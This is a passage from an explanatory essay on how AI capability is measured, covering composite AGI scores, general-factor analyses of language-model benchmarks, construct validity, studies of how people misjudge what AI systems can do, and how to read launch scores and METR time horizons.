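On this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4, but it no longer looks more than halfway to AGI.

But the 24% figure depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, and GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with a floor of a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the coherence score about 36%. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect. But no memory test can detect a millionth of human ability, so a floor of 1% would be at least as easy to defend.

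Small improvements near zero have similarly large effects. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. Such a large increase may be right if memory is the bottleneck, since the new model could do many jobs the old one couldn't. But that assumption is built into the formula, and the score would rise just as much for a similar first gain in musical judgment.

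Strict averages also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on one of the five skills that make up on-the-spot reasoning, working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within that domain, GPT-5's score there drops from 70% to 5%. Dividing abilities finely enough could reveal a zero in almost anybody's profile.

Fourati cites other tests as support, pointing out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the puzzle designers could have lowered those scores by making the puzzles harder, without any change in GPT-5. The better argument for the measure is that it shows unevenness, but a reader can also see that from the list of ten scores.

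### A profile measured against people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a March 2026 framework from Google DeepMind researchers, proposes reporting only such a list. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

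An evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should check them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should represent adults with at least a high school education.
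3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed.

Percentiles from the human sample are easier to interpret than the composite score. Full marks in *A Definition of AGI* represent someone highly proficient in every domain, so most well-educated adults would presumably score below 100%, and it is hard to know how far GPT-5's 57% is from an ordinary person's score. A system at the 30th percentile for attention, by contrast, did better than 30% of the people tested.

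DeepMind's researchers say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. This is a high standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand (one half to the tenth power) would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are related, so the true share is larger, but a typical person is still below the median on several.

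A profile still has some of the problems of averaging, because testers have to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. They also have to decide whether a system may use tools. DeepMind's researchers prefer to test the whole system, including whatever its maker has built into it. But they point out that if a system answers a history question by searching the web, the test no longer measures its memory.

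The framework's main limitation is that nobody has published a full set of results, and the three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Good tests were scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* the company announced $200,000 in prizes for new ones. The framework can't settle an argument about Astra until testers have results for both Astra and a human sample.

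### How correlated scores produce a general factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean a single quantity that underlies many mental abilities, rather than a long list of abilities. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g*, influenced performance on all of them.

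The usual way to look for such a quantity is to find the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Statisticians call it the first principal component. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, *r*, and there are *k* tests, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

With five unrelated tests (*r* = 0), the general factor accounts for 20% of the variance, the same as one test's share. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4, it accounts for 52%, and at 0.9 it accounts for 92%. A large general factor is therefore another way of describing high correlations and can't explain them by itself.

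Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that, in people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. Different collections of tests yield factors that correlate at more than 0.95, so the component is not just a product of one set of questions. It also helps predict how well people do in school and at work, and even their health.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the general factor in test scores. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and others have suggested the speed of the brain or a particular network within it. Other explanations don't involve a single cause. Every test may draw on many small mental processes, and any two tests will share some of them. Or abilities may help one another grow, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books. Krakauer separates the statistical factor, which hardly anyone disputes,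 from the claim that some real capacity in the mind produces it.

### What the analyses of language models find

To do the same calculation for AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this with 591 models from a public leaderboard and found one factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They had first tried to group the benchmarks by human abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fitted the data acceptably.

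Later analyses have all found a large factor, but their estimates of its size differ. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer's figure was 90%, from 19 models on five benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI found only about half, from a more varied collection. The result depends heavily on the choice of models and tests, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of AI.

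One factor may also be too few. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 language models and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modeling. Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this three-factor model fell short of the usual standards of fit, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so small a sample.

Epoch AI also found a second, borderline component. Models high on it were good at working as agents, for example in a simulated company, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models became better at those tasks without becoming equally good at everything else.

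A general factor may explain less of the variation in scores among more recent models. When Krakauer grouped models by release date, the share of variance explained by the first component on four benchmarks peaked at 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024. It fell to 64% for models released from September 2024 through 2025, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that long reasoning helped much more with hard mathematics than with general knowledge, which made the scores less correlated.

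That is plausible, but the last group contains only four models, too few for a firm conclusion. The correlations can also fall even if models are no more specialized than before. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years correlate strongly, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. Models from a single year differ less overall, so small strengths and weaknesses have more effect on the rankings, which can weaken the correlations.

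### Why the factor doesn't describe a single model

The calculation of a general factor compares models with each other and ignores how hard each test is. Suppose that three models take a reading test and a test of puzzles in pictures:

| Model | Reading | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% |
| B | 75% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 15% |

The two sets of scores rise together in even steps, so the correlation is 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variation. Yet every one of these models is good at reading and terrible at picture puzzles. A large general factor shows only that a model that is better than others at one thing tends to be better than them at other things, though it can seem to confirm what people often assume, that an AI's abilities move together as a person's do.

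The factor also doesn't show that one mechanism is responsible for the different abilities. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. In language models, size could similarly explain why abilities are correlated. Kearns fitted a statistical model that represents a network's size separately from its capabilities, and the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier work was largely a proxy for size. But size could also improve some real ability that helps with many tasks, so finding that larger models score higher doesn't settle whether they share such an ability.

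Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds.

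In the deep world, a high general score is a reason to expect a system to do well even on a task its makers never thought about, but in the contingent world there is no particular reason to expect this until somebody trains the system on that task. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialized training data as somewhat better evidence. The truth could easily be in between, with broad training producing some general ability and specialized training adding to it.

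### Whether a test measures the ability in its name

A composite score or a general factor can be no better than the tests behind it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A mathematics benchmark has low construct validity if models can pass by remembering the answers, or if the answer key is full of mistakes. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found common problems in how benchmark makers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored results. These problems weakened the conclusions people drew from the benchmarks.

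Kearns explains how researchers can use correlations to check construct validity. Two mathematics tests should rank models similarly, and their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the ranking from a history test. If every pair of tests correlates equally, the scores provide no evidence that "mathematical ability" is separate from doing well on benchmarks in general.

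Language-model benchmarks pass the first check more clearly than the second. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The gap is in the right direction but small. (The group's notes on its method give the two figures the other way round, which would mean that the categories don't work at all.)

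A test that is valid for people may measure something else in a machine. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of working memory in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes are empty. Language models don't retain anything between moves, so the researchers gave them the full record of earlier moves. People given the same record scored about 98%, because remembering had been the hard part. Several models had the record but failed to use it, and did very badly on the harder picture version. A low score that would suggest poor memory in a person must therefore have had another cause in these models.

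The format of a question can also change which model looks more intelligent. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a text version of Raven's matrices, a classic reasoning test in which the test-taker fills in the missing cell of a pattern. With eight answers to choose from, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% and GPT-5 got 54%. When the models had to write the answer themselves, Claude fell to 38.5% while GPT-5 rose to 60.5%. Because the patterns were the same, a "reasoning" score from either version would partly measure how well the model handled the format.

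This is also a problem for *A Definition of AGI*, because it adapts tests that psychologists have validated on people. The paper reduces the risk by describing tasks instead of relying on one fixed set of questions, and it advises testers to rephrase questions in case a model has seen them. The drawback is that different graders may use different questions and reach different totals.

### What one score can predict

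A single score is most useful for predicting results on tests like those that produced it. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which the original GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. For each benchmark, Epoch AI then fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value into an expected score. A small gain in the index should raise the benchmark score a lot where the curve is steep, while even a large gain makes little difference where it is flat.

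The index has a margin of error, which matters when models are close. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a range of about 159 to 166 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, a range of 159 to 165. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the index can't show which model is more capable. Both are clearly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, whose range ends at 155.

The index predicts some benchmarks better than others. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and the individual benchmarks, but the lowest is 0.46. These figures overstate how well the index predicts, because it is calculated from scores on the same benchmarks.

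A harder check is predicting performance on new tasks. Kearns reports that in 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced seven benchmark scores for 77 models to three numbers, then used weaker models' results to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside the seven. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or the computing power used in training. This is good evidence that scores on familiar tests can predict performance on some unfamiliar ones. However, the predictions used three numbers rather than one, although the first accounted for about 80% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

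A general score may be no help in choosing a model for a task unlike the familiar benchmarks. Among the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, the average over 11 standard benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.09 with scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices. Picking a model for those puzzles by its general score would have worked about as well as picking one at random, and testing each model on 20 of the puzzles would have worked better. The sample was at most ten models, however, and newer ones may be different.

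## Correcting for how people guess at untested abilities

Nobody can test an AI on everything before using it. People watch it do a few things, or read that it has done them, and guess what else it can do. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on these guesses and repeatedly found the same mistakes, which lead people to overestimate AI in some situations and underestimate it in others.

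Most of the experiments used systems far weaker than Astra, so their figures for AI performance are out of date. The findings about how people reason may stay accurate for longer, since people change more slowly than models do.

### Expecting an AI to be equally good at everything

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score. Some also estimated another person's score, and others an AI's. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

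A third of the participants never learned the true scores. On average, they thought the AI had answered 3.0 more questions correctly per set than they themselves had, and the other person 0.8 more. The rest saw the true scores after each set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

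Participants could also tell that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they thought its scores on the four topics were much more closely linked than a person's. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. In fact, the AIs and the people varied across topics in much the same way.

The bias can make people underrate an AI as well as overrate it. When participants learned that a weak AI had done badly in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though they had been underestimating it on mathematics and video games. They kept their estimates too close to the AI's overall average, so the estimates were too low for its best topics and too high for its worst.

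Their assumption had some basis, since benchmark scores tend to rise together from one model to the next. The choice of trivia may have favored the AI, because people already expect computers to be good at recalling facts. The 3.0-point advantage is therefore a poor guide to what people would expect of an AI therapist.

### Generalizing from one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how a single answer changes people's expectations of a language model. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, literature and logic.

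They call the pattern in these revisions the *human generalization function*, and write it as

$$b(x\mid x',f)$$

Seeing how a model answered one question can change a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. For most random pairs of questions, however, people didn't change their estimates at all. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, has little bearing on arithmetic. When people did change their estimates, they did so in fairly regular ways. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that had and one that hadn't, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time.

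These beliefs matter because people use a model for the things they think it can do. On a benchmark, the tester fixes the questions in advance. In ordinary use, the user chooses them, so the share of correct answers is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

where *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *h* is the share of the user's questions that are question *x*. The user picks questions partly on the basis of what the model has done before. A model that impresses people may therefore get harder questions than one that doesn't.

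Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. Suppose a user has 30 questions of each type. The first model's limits are easy to see, so the user gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it scores 100%. The second model seems good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it all 90 questions, and it gets 60 right, or 67%.

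The second model can do everything the first can and more, but its answers are less reliable for this user. It produces 30 more correct answers and 30 more wrong ones. The user is better off if they can easily check the answers, and worse off if each mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight real models with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, GPT-4 matched those beliefs best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest at 0.466. For a cautious user who wants to be 99% sure, Alpaca scored highest at 0.392 and GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379.

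The cautious user's score counts one wrong answer as heavily as 99 right ones, so it depends almost entirely on whether people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. By this measure, people were more overconfident about GPT-4 than about the weaker models, but the difference is tiny and a computer estimated the beliefs. The result is a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will be safer to rely on, but it doesn't show that better models usually make things worse.

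### Assuming that AI finds the same things hard

People may generalize badly from an AI's mistakes because they judge them as they would a person's. Someone who can't add probably can't do calculus either. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same reasoning to ChatGPT, using 414 math problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right and people got 67%, but a problem's difficulty for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

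Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder. Difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as their predictions for people (a slope of −0.32 compared with −0.65). They therefore made some allowance for ChatGPT not being human, but the right slope was close to zero. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem and gained more when it solved a hard one.

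Researchers can make this mistake too. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), models often show "potemkin understanding", in which they pass one test of a concept but fail another that anyone who understood it would find easy. For example, a model might define "metaphor" correctly but fail to recognize metaphors in a text.

Dreyfuss and Raux predicted that this way of thinking would lead people to use AI for everything or nothing. Someone who sees an AI beat people at hard problems will conclude that it is more able than people, and so expect it to beat them at easy problems too. To test this, the researchers had participants assign each of 60 problems to a human or an AI, and told them after each one whether their choice had solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. The AI solved 66% of each.

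At the end, participants chose whether people or the AI would do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best choice was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would produce about 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would produce 13.2. Even after 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of participants gave the AI everything, and only 55% made the best choice. Giving the AI everything would lose only about 1.2 correct answers here, but it would lose more if people had a larger advantage on the easy problems.

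GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would presumably solve nearly all of these school problems. But newer models can also fail where people succeed. In the spring of 2026, for instance, they scored very low on ARC-AGI-3's games, and some readers took this as proof of a general lack of intelligence.

### Underestimating an AI after a strange mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux also found that people can lose too much confidence in an AI when its mistakes seem strange. They used Dewey, a chatbot that gives parents advice and sometimes answers the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

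The researchers showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real mistakes that Dewey had made. The mistakes were about equally useless, but some participants saw ones a reasonable person might make and others saw odder ones. The odder mistakes reduced trust by 75% more. Afterward, 39% of those who had seen the odder mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% and 3.3% of the two groups, respectively, went on to use it.

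Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so many of these parents turned down a good source of advice. They had seen only failures, though, and a strange mistake may be a reasonable cause for worry. If an AI fails in ways nobody would expect, it's harder for users to know when to check its answers. That is a reason to check more often, but it doesn't show that the AI makes more mistakes.

Other research has found that mistakes have a large effect on people's confidence in a system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became reluctant to use a computer's forecasts after watching it make mistakes, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Vafa and colleagues similarly predicted that people would have, on average, a 46% chance of revising their beliefs after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a correct one.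 For example, if a model can't answer a basic question about colors, people are likely to doubt that it can do chemistry, but a correct answer about colors won't persuade them that it can.

So the same person may expect too much of an AI before trying it and too little after its first silly mistake. This may help explain why enthusiasts and skeptics form opposite opinions of the same chatbot. Someone who starts with a hard question that it answers well gets a very different first impression from someone who catches it misspelling a word.

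### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

People also have to guess what an AI will do when there is no correct answer, for example when they let it spend money for them. They are then guessing at its *propensity*, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, report an experiment on this from January 2025. They gave 300 people a series of decisions about money, such as how much to bet or how much to share with a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

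| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a risky gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions that participants had also made for themselves, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected the AI to share their own tendencies, so generous participants predicted a generous AI and risk-takers predicted one that took risks. This pattern also appeared in a decision they hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just remembering and repeating their own answers.

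People make much the same mistake about one another. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict what other humans would choose, the participants projected their own preferences about as strongly. But their average predictions were more accurate, because other humans are more like them.

GPT-4o's choices may not carry over to newer models, because it had to answer immediately and a model that reasons first might have chosen differently. People's tendency to project their own preferences onto the AI is less likely to depend on the model, because people with different preferences were all predicting the same AI's choices and most of them can't have been right.

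He and colleagues also prove that making an AI more humanlike can leave people worse off if they already overestimate how humanlike it is. Suppose an AI improves from terrible to bad at choosing what its users want. Users who overestimate it may now start letting it make decisions that they would still make better themselves.

### Whether practice and expertise help

There is only weak evidence that people guess better as they get used to AI. In a study by He and colleagues, participants reported using AI about two days a week on average. Those with more experience did not predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately, and they projected their own preferences onto it about as much as less experienced participants did.

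Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people in total. The tasks were simple ones that anyone could do in under five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. Participants expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. Their estimate of how long the tasks would take without help was roughly right (99 seconds, when the actual figure was 94), but they expected the tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, and they took 86. Writing the prompt took up more than half of those 86 seconds.

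On the easier tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone. A related paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), likewise found that AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks but no time on the easier ones. The chatbot can easily add two numbers, so a lack of ability doesn't explain these results. People who correctly judge that an AI can do a task may still be wrong to think that using it will help.

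Practice made this worse. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose how to do the next ones. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less likely to think the tasks would be faster to do alone. The experiment covered only one short session, so it doesn't show the effects of months of regular use.

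Experts can misjudge AI too, even in their own fields. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which management consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive overall when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it. In another study they cite, radiologists given good AI predictions didn't diagnose more accurately, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. Yu and colleagues point to professional programmers who took 19% longer with AI help, contrary to expectations.

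These people were experts in consulting, medicine or programming, but that doesn't make them experts at predicting AI. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have known little about AI, and suggest repeating the work with people who use it regularly at work. Someone who has spent a year checking one model's answers to one type of question could well be much better at predicting them than the participants in any of these experiments.

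### Whether the word "AI" raises expectations

The experiments give only limited support to the plausible claim, often made by critics of AI companies, that humanlike language makes people overestimate what AI systems can do. On this view, even calling a program "intelligent" exaggerates its abilities, and calling it "generally intelligent" exaggerates them more.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 people about a system given one of ten names, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". The name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed and 14% in how humanlike it seemed. People thought a system called "artificial intelligence" was more competent than one called "machine learning" or an "algorithm", but not clearly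 more competent than one called a "computer program".

But the name made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the system could do 13 specific tasks better than a human. On a five-point scale, every other name's average was within 0.14 points of the average for "artificial intelligence". The task mattered far more, since people trusted the machine to predict the weather but trusted other humans to diagnose mental illness, and the averages for those two tasks were 1.8 points apart. Langer and colleagues suggest that asking for a comparison with humans may have hidden some of the name's effect, because people may have treated every name as "not a human".

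In a second study, 622 people read about a decision at work that either a manager or a machine had made. They thought the machine was fairer, and trusted it more, when the text called it an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" rather than "artificial intelligence". So a name that makes a system sound powerful can also make people trust it less. The name didn't affect their answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

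These studies came out before ChatGPT, when "artificial intelligence" may have brought different things to mind. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, collected data between January and May 2026. Their 815 participants answered questions about AI, read several pages of articles about it and answered more questions. For the main comparison, the researchers prepared two versions of each article. For instance, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

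The articles had almost the same effect whether or not they used humanlike words. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whether people expected AI to match human doctors within 10 to 20 years. The evidence favored little or no difference between the two versions for 12 of them, and was inconclusive for the other, which was about teachers. What the articles said mattered more. A separate group read articles about the dangers of AI and came away with a lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

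One possible reason is that people get their impression of a mind from talking to the system rather than from reading about it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. They think knowing the text comes from a computer may not be enough to prevent it. In 2023, one in five American adults already believed some AI systems were sentient, according to Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*.

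The Raspberry Pi Foundation (2025), which promotes computing education, advises teachers to stop saying "an AI" and to replace "understands" with "analyses". This takes little effort and may help children who hear careful language for years, an effect that single-session experiments can't measure. But the evidence so far suggests that changing a few words in an article has little effect on its adult readers.

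Neither Langer's team nor Hou's compared "AGI" with a plainer term. "AGI" may have a stronger effect than "AI" because it explicitly refers to ability in every area, and so encourages people's existing general intelligence bias. Researchers could easily test this by describing the same results to two groups, calling the system AGI for only one of them, and asking both what else the system can do.

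### Corrections and the evidence for them

Making an AI seem less like a person can help when people are learning what it can do. Dreyfuss and Raux ran their assignment game in two versions. In the version whose results are given above, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the text described it as actively doing things. In the other, it was a nameless "black box". With the black box, 15% of people gave the AI every problem, down from 34%, and 73% made the best choice, up from 55%.

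This result is encouraging, but the game had only 117 players, and the researchers changed several features at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered. The result also doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues. Their participants read about AI in general, while the players watched one system succeed and fail. Treating that system as a black box may have helped the players notice that its results didn't follow the human pattern.

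Feedback helps too. Kelly and colleagues' participants improved quickly once they saw real scores, but even after 16 sets they had not fully learned which topics the AI was good and bad at. People who use an AI for several kinds of work could therefore keep a separate tally of its results for each kind, so that they are less likely to let success at one make up for failure at another.

Another approach is to show people how an AI's answer changes when the question changes. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research in which such examples helped people predict what an AI would do. A manager considering a model to screen job applications could change one detail at a time, such as a date or the order of two jobs, and see whether the recommendation changes when it shouldn't.

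A designer can also spare users some of the guessing. In a 2023 study described by He and colleagues, Noti and Chen built an AI that gave advice only when the advice was likely to help. People made better decisions with it than with one that always gave advice. This works only if the designer can tell when the advice will help, which is harder for a general chatbot than for a system with one job.

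For most people, the most direct correction is to replace the guess with a small test. A shop owner who wants a model to answer customers' emails could take 20 real ones, write down how many good replies to expect, and then count how many the model produces. The sample should include routine emails as well as difficult ones, because a model that handles an angry complaint well may still get the opening hours wrong. The owner should also time the work, including writing the prompts and checking the replies.

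A perfect result in a test this small isn't proof of reliability. A model that fails one email in seven would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right, since

$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{20}\approx 0.046$$

If a bad reply would only annoy someone, a test of 20 emails may be enough. If it could lose the shop a major customer, the owner needs a longer test or a person to read each reply before it goes out.

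The same test can correct an underestimate. If the model answers one of 20 emails with advice about baby food, the owner will remember that reply long after forgetting the 19 good ones. But the score is still 19 out of 20, which the owner can compare with the staff's accuracy.

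## Predicting what a system can do in real work

A shop owner who tries a system on 20 emails learns how it does at one job. For most other work, people have to guess from scores others have published how a system that got 72.6% on a test will do on tasks the test doesn't contain. To guess sensibly, they need to know what the percentage counts and how reliable their own work has to be.

### What Astra's launch scores count

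OpenAI published these four scores, among dozens of others, at Astra's launch:

| Test | What it asks for | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very difficult mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Do professional tasks from 55 industry fields | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out automation tasks with many steps | 41.4% |

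Astra may be nearly perfect at mathematics and mediocre at office work, but these percentages can't establish that, because each test has its own difficulty and scoring method. FrontierMath answers are marked right or wrong, while the OSWorld figure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. A system that did about three quarters of every task and finished none could score as high as Astra did. An office manager who needs finished expense reports would want to know the share of tasks completed, which OpenAI's table doesn't give. The OSWorld figure also covers only the tasks that work without internet access.

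The tests also change. OpenAI's table labels the FrontierMath set "v2" and dates the OSWorld version to August 8, 2026. More than 300 experts built Agents' Last Exam, and its organizers keep releasing new tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reports that they also publish two sets of scores, one of which leaves out tasks that need commercial software or licensed data. Claude Fable 5 scored 22.0% on this exam in June and 48.7% in OpenAI's September table. New tasks, a different set of scores or a better harness could each explain the increase. Astra's 59.3% should therefore be compared with the 48.7% in the same table, not with the 22.0% from June.

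OpenAI reports the highest score achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so the four figures may come from different settings. A customer who uses one setting for everything may not get all four results.

Scores can also depend heavily on whether the tasks are new. ExploitBench tests whether a system can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that models might have already seen these older vulnerabilities, so it built a second version from ones found in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0%. The recent vulnerabilities may also be harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a security team should expect Astra's performance on next month's software to be closer to 39% than to 100%.

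A general score would have been a poor guide to how Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and Sol scored 60.9. But on AutomationBench, Astra more than doubled Sol's 18.1%. MindStudio, a software vendor, described the release as "same intelligence, much better agent".

### Converting scores into hours of human work

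METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, tries to make results easier to interpret by expressing them in human working time. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR hires skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

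$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

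$$t_{80}=h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took both figures from the data file behind METR's page. Together they imply that β is about 0.6, from which one can work out the rest of the curve:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
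|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |

Someone who needs a model with a 12-hour horizon to succeed four times out of five should therefore expect that only on tasks that take about an hour. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them.

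### What a 12-hour horizon leaves out

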